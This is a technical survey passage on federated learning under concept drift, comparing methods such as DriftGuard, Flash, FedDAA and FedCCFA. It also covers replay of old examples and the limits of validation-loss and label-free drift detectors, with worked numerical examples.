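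FedDAG's clients send class counts too. Pramanik and colleagues suggest protecting the counts with noise, encryption that lets the server calculate without reading them, or secure hardware on the server, but they did not implement any of these. Encryption and secure hardware avoid the loss of accuracy from noise but require more computation or trust in the hardware.

### DriftGuard: choosing which devices retrain together

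Even a perfect grouping doesn't determine how much each group has to retrain. If every group has its own complete model, several groups may learn the same thing separately. *DriftGuard* (Han, Wu and Varghese, 2026) divides the model into a part that all devices share and a part specific to each group.

The shared part contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that chooses which of them process each input. Similar inputs tend to activate the same experts. At each time step, every device runs the model on recent data and sends the server its accuracy and a matrix of average gate activations for each class. The server groups devices with similar matrices and merges any group that is too small into its nearest neighbour. It then makes two decisions:

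- If a group's average accuracy is below a threshold, only that group retrains, and it updates only its own part of the model.
- If the average accuracy of all devices is below a threshold, every device retrains the shared part.

Both can happen in the same time step. Han and colleagues simulated 20 devices over 30 time steps, with two or three devices starting to drift at each step. The drifts were changes in visual style, for example from photographs to sketches, and some took several steps. Such drifts can leave a label histogram unchanged, so this simulation complements the tests of Fielding.

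On PACS, a set of images in four styles, DriftGuard and all five alternatives reached about 60% accuracy with a convolutional network. DriftGuard needed 57% less computation than the alternative that needed the least, and 63% less than separate models for each group. It retrained the shared part once, while a system that retrained everything whenever average accuracy fell did so 13 times. With a vision transformer instead, separate models reached 49% accuracy, compared with 59% for DriftGuard. Each device received 30 images per time step, so small groups probably had too little data to train a whole model.

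The amount of computation saved depends on the accuracy threshold for retraining the shared part. On another dataset, raising the threshold from 48% to 59% increased computation by a factor of about 2.6 and improved accuracy by only one point. The models' average accuracy was about 60%, so with a 59% threshold, both drift and ordinary variation trigger retraining. On 20 Raspberry Pi computers, DriftGuard reduced retraining time by up to 20% compared with the least resource-intensive alternative, a smaller gain than the operation counts suggest.

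DriftGuard reduces training, but it still requires every device to run the model and report at every time step. That is easy with 20 devices that are always online. If there were thousands of phones and 5% were available at once, the server would have to use old reports from most of them, and a group's average accuracy would partly reflect data its members no longer have.

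## Retraining after a drift: how fast to learn and which old data to keep

Once the server has regrouped the clients, each group retrains its model. The designer has to decide how strongly the model should respond to new data and whether clients should keep training on their old data.

Whether old data helps depends on the kind of drift. Suppose a client has 1,500 old examples and 500 new ones, and a real drift has swapped two labels. For those two classes, the old examples outnumber the new ones three to one, so a model trained on all 2,000 keeps predicting the old labels. The client should drop the old data, or at least the old examples of those two classes. If someone has instead turned the client's camera on its side, the old labels are still correct. Dropping the old images would remove three quarters of the client's training data, and the model would gradually get worse at upright images.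 Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

After label shift, the old examples have the right labels but in outdated proportions. In the earlier flu example, a model trained on old data would overestimate how likely a patient with the symptom is to have flu. The client can correct this by weighting each old example by its label's new frequency divided by its old frequency. Flu fell from half of all cases to a tenth, so the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for flu and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for colds.

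### Changing how fast a single model learns

Early methods for federated drift keep one model for all clients, and some adjust its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training usually ends with small steps because they average out noise in the data, but small steps also slow the response to a drift. If each round moves a weight 1% of the remaining distance to its best value, covering 90% of the distance to a new best value takes about 230 rounds. At 10% per round it takes only 22, but noise in the updates then gives the weight about ten times the variance.

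Canonaco and colleagues published Adaptive-FedAvg in 2021 to try to combine the advantages of high and low learning rates. The server tracks how much the updates vary, raises the learning rate when the variation grows, and lowers it as training stabilizes. The initial rate still matters. Jothimurugesan and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best on all their datasets except SINE-2, where they used 0.1 and accuracy varied widely between runs.

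Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Flash*, start from FedYogi, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent updates. This keeps training stable when each round involves different clients. After a drift, however, the larger updates increase the divisor, which holds back the model when it most needs to change. Flash corrects for this as follows:

1. Each client trains until pass number e over its data lowers its validation loss by less than γ/e, where γ is a fixed threshold, or until it reaches a maximum number of passes. A client whose data no longer fits the model tends to train for longer and return a larger update.
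2. The server averages the clients' changes to the weights, Δ, and updates two running averages, m for Δ and v for Δ².
3. The server updates a third running average, d_new = β · d + (1 − β)(Δ² − v), which grows when updates suddenly become larger. The factor β is ‖v_old‖ / (‖Δ² − v‖ + ‖v_old‖), so a large jump counts almost fully at once.
4. The server changes the weights by η · m / (√v − d + τ), where η is the server's learning rate and τ is a small constant.

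Suppose a weight's updates have typically been 0.01, so √v is 0.01 and d is close to zero. A drift then produces an update of 0.1. If v gives each new squared update a weight of 1%, √v rises to 0.014. Ignoring τ, the effective learning rate would fall by 29% without d. With d at 0.0097, the divisor √v − d is 0.0044, so the rate more than doubles.

Flash's printed formula can fail after a larger jump. With an update of 0.2, the divisor is −0.017 before adding τ, and the model moves in the wrong direction unless τ is greater than 0.017. Implementations of Flash should keep the divisor above a positive minimum.

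Panchal and colleagues tested Flash on three image datasets with drifts that reached all clients at the same time. At the drift, Flash's accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points more than that of an oracle given the time of the drift, compared with 3.2 to 9.2 points more for the best alternatives. Flash also reduced the clients' training passes by 10 to 12%. However, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (2025) found that methods that adapt the learning rate struggled to limit the fall in accuracy under periodic drift on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

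Casado, Lema and colleagues (2021) introduced CDA-FedAvg in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation for Federated and Continual Learning*. It also keeps one model but manages the training data instead. Its clients detect drift locally, keep a short-term and a long-term memory of examples, and mix stored examples with new ones during training, a technique known as rehearsal or replay. *Towards Privacy-Aware and Personalised Assistive Robots* (2024), which summarises the work, reports that common federated methods can lose up to 25% of their performance on changing data.

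### When one model is enough

One model can be enough when all clients drift together to the same labelling rule, or when only their inputs change. It can't serve clients with conflicting rules, whatever its learning rate.

*Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, which introduced FedCCFA, tests a drift at round 100 of 200, when 30% of the clients swap labels 1 and 2, 30% swap 3 and 4, and 40% swap 5 and 6. A single model that predicts the majority's labels is then right for 70% of clients on classes 1 to 4, for 60% on classes 5 and 6, and for everyone on the remaining four. It can therefore keep at most about 80% of its earlier accuracy.

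On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, federated averaging reached 78.6% accuracy without drift, so the limit after the label swaps was about 63%. After the swaps, federated averaging reached 61.0%, Adaptive-FedAvg 60.9% and Flash 59.8%. In another experiment, a second swap at round 150 restored the original labels, and all three methods recovered to about 78%. On Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, Flash ended at 10.0%, the level of random guessing, in all three runs. An unstable divisor is one possible cause.

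Splitting clients unnecessarily can also lower accuracy. Without any drift, IFCA with four models reached only 64.1% on CIFAR-10, because clients with the same labelling rule spread their data over several models.

### FedDAA: choosing the data for each client

FedDAA, the method of Peng and Tang, trains several models and decides separately for each client whether to keep old data. At each time step:

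1. Each client runs a shared model on its new labelled examples and averages the model's outputs separately for each label. With R classes this gives an R × R matrix, in which column r is (1/n_r) Σ h(x_i), summed over the n_r examples with label r. Here h(x_i) is the model's list of class scores for input x_i.
2. The server groups the matrices by k-means. It tries every number of groups from two up to a maximum and keeps the one with the best silhouette score.
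3. Each client computes a second matrix from the previous time step's data, then finds the group centre nearest to each of its two matrices.
4. If the old and new matrices fall in different groups, FedDAA declares real drift and the client trains only on new data. Otherwise the client also trains on the previous step's data.

Suppose a model distinguishes cats from dogs and gives the correct class an average score of 0.9. The columns of the matrix are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the labels are swapped, the columns swap too, and the distance between the old and new matrices is √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6. If the client instead starts receiving more dogs, the columns hardly change. FedDAA can therefore group two hospitals that follow the same diagnostic rule but see very different numbers of each disease, whereas FedDrift would keep them separate.

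For training, FedDAA adopts FedRC's method, in which a client can belong partly to several groups. When client k trains model c, each example has a weight proportional to

α_k,c · exp(−loss) / A_c(y),

where α_k,c is the client's share in group c, and A_c(y) is how common label y is in that group's data. The division stops a model from attracting examples merely because their label is common in its group. The method is expensive, because each participating client receives and trains every group's model in every round. FedDrift sends every model to every client only once per time step.

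### FedDAA's results

Peng and Tang used 60 clients and six time steps of 40 rounds each, with half the clients taking part in each round. The number of labelling rules rose from two to four over the first three steps. The new rules relabelled all or nearly all classes, for example by adding one to each label. Peng and Tang also rotated all clients' images by the same angle, 0, 120 and 240 degrees in turn, and changed label frequencies at each step. The table gives average accuracy in per cent across clients and time steps, over five runs.

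| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 42.5 | 35.2 | 27.2 |
| Adaptive-FedAvg | 51.2 | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Flash | 50.2 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| FedRC | 56.8 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| FedDrift | 62.5 | 58.2 | 44.4 |
| FedDAA | 71.0 | 66.0 | 52.7 |
| Oracle | 72.3 | 66.6 | 53.0 |

FedDAA beat FedDrift by 7.84 to 8.52 points and came within 1.3 points of the oracle. The scores of the single-model methods are hard to explain. Adaptive-FedAvg and Flash scored over 50% on Fashion-MNIST, but with ten equally common classes and these conflicting rules, no single model could average more than about 35% over the six steps. The limit would be somewhat higher if label frequencies were uneven, or if each client's locally trained copy were scored instead of the shared model. The comparison with FedDrift is more informative because FedDAA and FedDrift both train several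 models.

Choosing the number of groups contributed more to FedDAA's accuracy than choosing which data to keep. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 9.1 points without the procedure that sets the number of groups, by 4.8 points without the rule for when to use old data, and by 3.6 points without real-drift detection.

Peng and Tang also tested for forgetting on CIFAR-10 at the sixth time step, when clients were receiving images rotated by 240 degrees. These are the averages over the four labelling rules:

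| Rotation of test images | Last time step with new images of this kind | FedDrift | FedDAA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240° | 6 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| 120° | 5 | 43.5 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| 0° | 4 | 34.3 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

FedDAA was only about one point more accurate than FedDrift on current images. Its advantage was large on rotations that clients were no longer receiving, which matters if those rotations are likely to return. FedDAA had also begun to forget old rotations, because it keeps data from only one earlier time step. By the sixth step it was no longer training on upright images, and its accuracy on them was 7 points lower than on current ones.

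Peng and Tang attribute FedDrift's forgetting to discarded data, but Jothimurugesan and colleagues designed FedDrift to keep training each group on all the data assigned to it. The forgetting more likely happens because rotation raises the loss just as new labels do, so FedDrift starts new groups and splits the data for one labelling rule among several models. Peng and Tang did observe that FedDrift tended to use more groups.

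### Changes in the inputs can look like real drift

Column r of the matrix averages the model's outputs over the inputs that have label r, so it depends on P(x given y), although Peng and Tang treat the matrix as a summary of P(y given x). Label shift leaves P(x given y) unchanged, so it doesn't change the matrix. Covariate shift usually changes P(x given y), so it can change the matrix even though every label is still right.

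Suppose half of a city's street cameras are in fog, and fog lowers the model's average score for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6. With two classes, the clear and foggy matrices are √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6 apart. If the cameras are otherwise alike, k-means cleanly separates their matrices into a clear group and a foggy group. When fog reaches another camera, its matrix moves to the foggy group, and FedDAA classifies the change as real drift. The camera then drops its clear-weather images, a mistake FedDAA is supposed to prevent.

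Whether the foggy camera keeps its old data also depends on the other clients. If the rest of the city has clear weather and the second group has clients with swapped labels, the camera's matrix is 0.6 from the clear group's centre and 1.0 from the swapped group's, so the camera stays in the clear group and keeps its old data.

The experiments could not reveal this weakness because they rotated all clients' images at the same time. As a result, the differences between the new matrices came mainly from the clients' labels. A better test would rotate only some clients' images and leave their labels unchanged.

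FedDAA can also miss a real drift that affects every client at once. The server computes the group centres from new data only, so if every client adopts the same new rule, no centre represents the old one. A client's old and new matrices may then fall in the same group, and the client keeps old data that is now misleading. Conversely, FedDAA can detect a drift when all clients share one rule and nothing has changed, because the server still creates at least two groups and a client can cross between them by chance. Neither case arose in the experiments, which always had at least two rules and never retired an old one.

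In a small dataset, a label may have only two or three examples, which makes its column very noisy, or none, which leaves it without a column. The system needs a rule for filling in missing columns.

A client with enough labelled data could test whether its old data helps. It would set aside some new examples, train one copy of the model on the remaining new data and another on that data plus the old data, and compare their losses on the examples set aside. This requires training two models instead of one. The test also measures performance only on current data, so it could favour dropping old data that would be useful if an earlier concept returned.

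### FedCCFA: keeping the features and relearning the labels

Even when old labels are wrong, much of what a model learned from the old data can remain useful. A network that recognises clothes needs to detect the same shapes and textures whatever the labels are. FedCCFA therefore splits the network into a feature extractor, which all clients share, and a classifier, which is the final layer. Each round has these steps:

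1. Each participating client receives the shared extractor and trains a temporary classifier on five examples per class. Every temporary classifier starts from the same weights, so any differences between them reflect differences in the clients' data.
2. The client trains its own classifier on all its data while keeping the extractor fixed. It then trains the extractor. By this point the classifier has learned any new labels, so the drift causes only small changes in the extractor.
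3. The server averages the extractors of all participating clients.
4. For each class separately, the server groups clients whose temporary classifiers have similar weights for that class. It then averages the corresponding weights of the clients' own classifiers within each group.

The distance between clients i and j for a class is the average, over all other participating clients q, of

|cos(i, q) − cos(j, q)|,

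where cos is the cosine distance between two clients' temporary weights for that class. Two clients are close if they resemble and differ from the same other clients. The server groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. With the settings in the paper, it joins any two clients less than 0.1 apart. This permits the chains of merges that FedDrift avoids.

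In the CIFAR-10 test with swapped labels, the distances clearly separated the clients. For class 1, clients that had swapped labels 1 and 2 were at most 0.10 from one another and at least 0.45 from all other clients.

FedCCFA also tries to make clients represent the same class with similar features. Each client sends the server its average feature vector for each class, and the server averages these within each group. During training, the client pulls each example's features towards the average for its class and away from those for other classes. The strength of this alignment is H/20, where H = −Σ p_r log p_r is the entropy of the client's label frequencies p_r. This strength is about 0.115 for ten equally common classes, but only 0.01 if 95% of the examples have one label and the rest have another.

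Reducing the alignment for clients with uneven data prevents a large loss of accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with extremely uneven labels, accuracy was 62.5% without alignment, 61.3% with the entropy rule, and 40.9% with a fixed strength of 1.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven labels. In the tests with 100 clients, 20 took part in each round. Ditto gives each client a personal model that stays close to a shared one.

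| Method | 20 clients, no drift | 20 clients, drift | 100 clients, no drift | 100 clients, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 78.6 | 61.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Flash | 78.0 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 60.5 |
| FedDrift | 78.6 | 48.2 | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Ditto | 77.0 | 67.5 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| FedCCFA | 78.4 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 73.2 |

FedCCFA lost less than two points to the drift. FedDrift's result partly reflects its difficulty merging models when clients have uneven data. The choice of threshold, δ, may also have hurt FedDrift. The researchers settled on 0.5 after tuning δ on data without drift, where a high threshold does no harm.

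The temporary classifiers are important for accurate grouping. With 100 clients, grouping by the temporary classifiers gave 73.2% accuracy after the drift, compared with 68.4% when grouping by the clients' ordinary classifiers and 73.6% when using the true groups. Removing feature alignment reduced accuracy by 1.8 points.

FedCCFA was less reliable on CINIC-10, a larger and harder set of photographs. With 20 clients, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 51.1% after the drift, almost the same as Ditto's. With more uneven labels it reached 40.9%, slightly below federated averaging at 42.2%. The researchers attribute this to a weak feature extractor, which left the classifiers with too little information for correct grouping.

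These experiments do not test what to do with old data, because the researchers relabelled each client's entire training set at the moment of drift, leaving no outdated labels. In practice, a client would have to remove or relabel its old examples before retraining its classifier.

### Replaying old examples

When old labels are still correct, replaying old examples can prevent forgetting. The main design choices are which examples to store, how often to replay them, and how to combine them with what other clients have learned.

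Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *C2FL*, study devices that move between areas with different data. Nearby devices form a group, elect a leader and average their models without a central server. When a device changes area, it adds its latest local dataset to its memory, and from then on it trains on current and stored data together. It also adopts the new group's model gradually:

w_new = (1 − α) · w_local + α · w_group, with α = min(0.3, s/30),

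where s is the number of rounds the device has spent in the area. The group's model has a weight of about 3% in the first round and 30% from the ninth round onwards. This prevents the new group from abruptly overwriting what the device learned elsewhere.

Domini and colleagues simulated 50 devices in four areas, using handwritten characters from EMNIST. A fifth of the devices changed area every 30 rounds, and each device received about 200 examples per round. Without replay, a device that moved was accurate only on data from its current area, whereas with C2FL it largely kept its accuracy on earlier areas. Replay without federated training also prevented much of the forgetting, but in the first 30 rounds, before any device had moved, it did worse than federated training without replay. C2FL performed best overall. Domini and colleagues show these results only as curves, averaged over ten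 runs for the overall comparison, so the gains are hard to quantify precisely.

They also placed no limit on the memory, which is unrealistic for a small device that moves often. *FlashbackCL* (2026) suggests that a simple limited memory can work well. It uses class-balanced reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of examples and represents the classes as evenly as possible. A more elaborate selection procedure added very little accuracy. With a ResNet-18 network, FlashbackCL improved on its predecessor, Flashback, by a relative 33%, but this was a single run. The data also switched abruptly between phases, so the study provides little evidence about gradual drift.

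*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* tests a limited memory on real measurements from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing. The stations trained a shared model on one year of data and then used it for three years to forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution and wind speed. Each station kept a permanent memory, with a representative selection of about 10% of the first year's data, and a second memory with the 300 most recent examples. During retraining, 80% of the replayed examples came from the permanent memory.

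If one station detects drift, all 12 retrain for five rounds, including those whose data hasn't changed. The stable stations keep the shared model from moving too far towards the drifted one. Suppose all stations have the same amount of data and the best weight for each is 2, then one station's best weight changes to 14. If only that station retrained, the shared weight would move towards 14. If all 12 retrain, it moves towards (11 × 2 + 14)/12 = 3. This protects the stable stations but does little for the drifted one, so a station whose data stays different would still need its own model.

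Involving every station also makes false alarms more wasteful. A station reports drift when its forecast error exceeds a threshold twice in a row. The threshold is the median error in the first year plus 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which for normally distributed errors is about one standard deviation above the median. Without drift, 16% of such errors would exceed the threshold. If they were also independent, at least one of the 12 stations would have two high errors in a row about 26% of the time.

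The study scores each method by its forecast error during the three years plus any increase in its error on the first year's data, so lower is better. Averaged over all three targets and three forecast lengths, two-tier replay scored 0.156 and replay from a single memory scored 0.176. Retraining only on recent data scored 0.189, which was no better than leaving the model unchanged (0.188).

The score somewhat favours two-tier replay because the permanent memory contains examples from the first year, which the study also uses to measure forgetting. The score also combines two errors, so better recall of the first year can look like better forecasting of new data. Reporting the two errors separately would show whether the stations' current forecasts improved too.

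Weather and pollution have seasonal patterns, so examples from the first year can remain useful. But a permanent memory would be harmful after a real drift, such as when a hospital changes how it diagnoses a disease. Four fifths of the replayed examples would then have labels based on the old way of diagnosing it, and newer data would never replace them. A system that might face such a change needs a way to delete or relabel stored examples.

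## What validation loss requires and what it misses

FedDrift uses loss to decide whether a client has drifted, which group it should join, and which groups to merge. For the first two decisions, it keeps no separate validation set because it validates on each client's new labelled examples before training on them. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) therefore describes the method as relying on validation loss.

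A client can use new examples as validation data only once, so it can't repeat the test until more data arrives. If none arrives, Jothimurugesan and colleagues leave the client in its old group.

### Labels, sample size and a trained model

Validation loss requires labels that arrive on time. A phone keyboard gets its label as soon as the user types the next word, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. If labels arrive two time steps late, the client detects drift at least two steps late and uses the wrong group's model in the meantime.

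Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, measured the effect of late labels on 19 data streams, each with a single classifier that retrained after every alarm. They scored accuracy by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. Delaying the labels by 500 examples lowered kappa from 0.84 to 0.68 on a stream of sensor readings, and from 0.44 to 0.27 on images of buildings near Venice's Rialto bridge. But on 13 of the 19 streams, a delay of half the training window lowered kappa by at most 0.01. The number of labels that arrived generally mattered more than the delay.

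Labels can also be expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimate that labelling 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 crowd workers. A federated client can't use crowd workers without showing them its data, so the client's owner usually has to label it.

Missing labels shrink the sample available for the loss test. If a client receives 500 examples per time step but labels for only 50 of them, it has to run the test on those 50, which makes false alarms far more common unless it raises the threshold.

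The model also has to be good enough for a drift to make it worse. Suppose ten digits are equally common and a drift swaps the labels 1 and 2. The model is right with probability a on every digit and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels. On the swapped digits, its accuracy changes from a to (1 − a)/9, so its overall error rises by

0.2 · (a − (1 − a)/9).

The rise in validation loss is 0.19 for a model with 95% accuracy, 0.11 for one with 60%, and zero for one that guesses at random. It exceeds δ = 0.04 only if accuracy was above 28% before the drift. A client whose data drifts early in training, when accuracy is still low, may therefore not detect the drift.

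### Old and new validation sets

Many systems do keep a separate validation set, and then its date matters. Take a model with 5% error and the same swap of the labels 1 and 2. The error rate depends on whether the model has already trained on the new labels and on when the client drew the validation set:

| | Old validation set | New validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training on the new data | 5% | about 24% |
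| Model after adapting to the new data | about 24% | 5% |

If the client keeps its old validation set and hasn't retrained the model, the error stays at 5% because neither has changed. If it redraws the set after the drift but scores the model only after training, the error is again 5% because the model has adapted to the same kind of data. The error reveals the drift only when the client scores the old model on new data, as FedDrift does, or the retrained model on old data.

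When a model that has adapted to drift is scored on a validation set from before the drift, its loss rises, and the client may wrongly conclude that the model has become worse. A common safeguard is to reject any update that raises validation loss. With an old validation set, this rule would reject the model that has correctly learned the new labels and keep the outdated one.

Brunner and Montuoro consider competing manufacturers that jointly train a model to predict defective parts. A change in one company's defect rate might reveal that it has started making a new product. They note that an old validation set may not show a weak shift, and a set drawn from the new data will not show it either.

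Even with the right combination of model and data, validation loss may miss a weak label shift. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of good parts and 3% of defective ones, and the share of defective parts doubles from 10% to 20%. The model's error on new data rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the client would need more than 50,000 labelled examples per time step to detect this rise even half the time. Counting the labels would make the doubling obvious.

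Brunner and Montuoro leave real drift out of their analysis because they expect it to be easy to detect. They argue that when clients' labelling rules conflict, no joint model can serve them all and every client's performance suffers. Large conflicts are easy to detect this way if someone scores the model on new labels. The small drift in the SEA data, which relabels 4.6% of the points, would often go undetected even with new labels.

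A client can avoid most of these problems by scoring the old model on each whole new batch, then holding out part of the batch, say a fifth, before training on the rest. It can later score the adapted model on held-out examples from both before and after the change. Holding out a fifth of each batch leaves the client with a fifth less training data.

### When loss rises without drift

Labelling mistakes can look like real drift. If a model has 5% error on a task with two classes and a new annotator mislabels 5% of the examples at random, the measured error becomes 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. The rise of 4.5 percentage points is above the usual threshold of δ = 0.04, although the correct labels haven't changed. The client can't tell a careless annotator from a new labelling rule using the loss alone, and would need to have some examples labelled a second time.

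A temporary fault causes a similar problem. If a broken sensor spoils one batch, FedDrift starts a new model and trains it on the faulty data. Jothimurugesan and colleagues assume that a system should respond to every drift it observes, but acknowledge that this may be undesirable for anomalies. They suggest adding anomaly detection to isolate groups formed around outliers, so that the server doesn't merge their models into good ones.

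Regrouping can itself raise the loss. In the earlier example, Fielding averages models with weights of 2 and 6, so the new group's model starts at 4. For a client whose best weight is 2, the loss then rises from 0 to 2, although its data hasn't changed. If the client tests for drift before training has corrected the model, it raises a false alarm.

Fielding avoids this problem because its clients monitor their label histograms rather than their loss. If a designer adds a rise in loss as a second trigger, however, one full regrouping could cause alarms that lead to another. To prevent this, clients can discard their stored losses after a regrouping and record new ones before testing again, but they would miss any drift that occurred in between.

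### Three kinds of data

Discussions of validation data often confuse the need for held-out examples with the need for labels. A client may have three kinds of data, each of which allows different calculations:

| Data | What the client can calculate | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples the model has not trained on | Loss on unseen data | FedDrift's drift test and choice of group |
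| Labelled training examples | Label histograms, model updates, average outputs for each class | Fielding, CFL, FedDAA |
| Inputs without labels | The distribution of the inputs, and the model's predictions and confidence | The label-free detectors described below |

A method that needs no validation set may still need a label for every example. Fielding, for instance, requires clients to count their labels. Clients without labels could count the model's predicted labels instead, but those depend only on the inputs and the model. If the true labels 1 and 2 are swapped, the model still makes the same predictions, so the histogram of predicted labels doesn't change.

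Loss on training examples isn't a substitute for validation loss either. After a client trains one group's model on its data, that model usually has the lowest loss on those examples, partly because it has already been fitted to them. A client that chooses its group by training loss therefore tends to stay in its current group.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a new labelling rule

Suppose a drift changes P(y given x) but leaves P(x) as it was. A detector has n new inputs x_1, …, x_n, a sample R of older data from before the drift, and a fixed model f. From these it calculates some number

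T = T(x_1, …, x_n, R, f)

and raises an alarm if T exceeds a limit c. T can be anything that doesn't involve the new labels, such as the model's average confidence, the share of inputs it assigns to one class, or the distance between the new inputs and the old ones.

The new inputs have the same distribution with or without the drift, and R and f are also unaffected by it. T therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so

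Pr(T > c with the drift) = Pr(T > c without the drift).

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. Even with more inputs or a better model, a detector that gives false alarms 5% of the time will detect the drift 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

Drift that changes the inputs only slightly is also hard to detect from the inputs alone. Let ε be the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With n independent inputs and a false-alarm rate of α, a test detects the drift with probability at most α + nε. If ε = 0.0001, a client with 500 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate detects the drift at most 10% of the time.

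The limit doesn't apply to every change in P(y given x). In the earlier flu example, the share of patients with the symptom falls from 50% to 18% as flu becomes rarer. A clinic could detect this label shift without any diagnoses, even though the shift also changes the probability that a patient with the symptom has flu.

The proof also requires a fixed model. If other clients have labels and continue to train a shared model, their new labels may change it. A client without labels could then notice that the model's outputs on the same inputs have changed.

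*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) demonstrated the limit on 4CR, an artificial dataset in which P(y given x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Both of the paper's methods begin with a label-free test, and neither detected any drift. DDM and two other detectors with access to all labels scored between 0.86 and 0.98 for both precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of drifts detected).

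### Detectors that expect the inputs to change too

Label-free detectors can work if real drift usually comes with a change in the inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic's method, MD3, tracks a running average of the share of inputs that fall in the margin, the region near the decision boundary where a classifier is least certain. For a linear support vector machine, the margin is the set of inputs with |w · x + b| ≤ 1. If the share moves too far from its usual value in either direction, MD3 requests labels for a batch of examples and retrains the classifier only if accuracy has fallen.

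MD3 monitors only the margin, so many harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger it. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on six datasets by shuffling the values of the features that mattered least to the classifier. MD3 raised no alarms, while a detector that compared histograms of all the features raised at least one on every dataset. When they shuffled the most important features instead, MD3 detected the drift every time. Both experiments changed the inputs, so neither tested a change in the labels alone.

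They also tested MD3 on four security datasets with natural drift. The table compares the support vector machine version with a detector that receives every label. Accuracies are percentages. The last column excludes the first 15% of each stream, which was labelled and used to train the initial classifier.

| Stream | Never retrained | Detector with all labels | MD3 | Share of labels MD3 requested |
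|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 18.9% |
| SpamAssassin | 67.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 12.6% |
| Phishing websites | 86.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 5.3% |
| Network intrusions | 79.6 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 7.9% |

MD3 can also miss drifts that change the inputs. In one artificial example, all the features shifted at once and the samples landed far from the boundary, many on the wrong side. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of samples in the margin fell by only 5 percentage points. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drifts rare. Comparing the old and new inputs directly would have caught this drift easily.

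The results also depend on the classifier. With a form of logistic regression that uses as few features as possible, MD3 detected no drift on the phishing data, and accuracy stayed at 86.9%. MD3 works best when a classifier bases its decisions on many features, because a change in some of them makes the classifier less certain.

STUDD (Cerqueira et al.) trains a student model to imitate the predictions of the original model, the teacher. It then applies the Page-Hinkley test to the rate at which the two disagree. This relies on the student imitating the teacher less well on unfamiliar inputs. Both models are fixed between alarms, so the disagreement depends only on the inputs and the proof applies.

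Compared with a model that never retrained, STUDD was more accurate on eight of the 19 streams, equally accurate on nine and less accurate on two, according to Cerqueira and colleagues' table, although they say it was more accurate on most. On a stream of bicycle rentals, its kappa was 0.02, the same as without retraining, while a loss-based detector with all labels reached 0.31. STUDD's main advantage is that it raises few alarms and so requests few labels. On the Rialto images, it used labels for 10% of the stream, compared with 50% or more for the other label-free detectors.

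Other detectors compare the inputs directly. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, propose a method for statistical process control, the routine monitoring of a process for unusual variation. They state explicitly that a method without labels can detect only drifts that change P(x). Their test has four steps:

1. Divide the training data, a reference sample from the same distribution, and the new inputs into n batches each.
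2. Measure the distance between each training batch and a reference batch.
3. Measure the distance between the same training batch and a batch of new inputs.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average.

The test assumes that the batches are independent and that the differences between distances are roughly normal, though normality matters less when there are many batches. Small batches keep the computation manageable because the time to calculate many distances grows with at least the square of the sample size. A hundred small comparisons can therefore be much faster than one large one.

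In simulations with 100 features, false-alarm rates were between 3% and 6%, close to the intended 5%. The best distance depended on the type of drift. When the mean of every feature rose by 0.04 standard deviations, the test missed 1% of drifts with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, but 91% with Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the features instead became slightly correlated, the test missed none with Kullback-Leibler divergence. Testing each feature separately missed almost all of these drifts, because no single feature's distribution had changed.

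The batched test usually did better than permutation tests, which shuffle the old and new data many times to see how large a distance chance can produce. But Tan and colleagues gave every method the same computing budget, which limited the permutation tests to samples of at most 100 inputs. The batched test had 5,000 or 10,000 inputs in each of its three samples. Samples that large are realistic for a bank, but a client that receives 500 examples per time step would need at least ten steps to collect 5,000.

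### Detectors that request a few labels

Yu and colleagues' Request-and-Reverify approach uses a label-free test to decide when to request labels and a second test to check the suspected drift. In one version, the system requests labels when the classifier's average uncertainty rises significantly, for equal numbers of examples from before and after the suspected change. It trains a classifier on the examples from one side of the change, tests it on those from the other, and compares the error with the errors from random splits of the same data. If the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, the error will be unusually high compared with those from the random splits.

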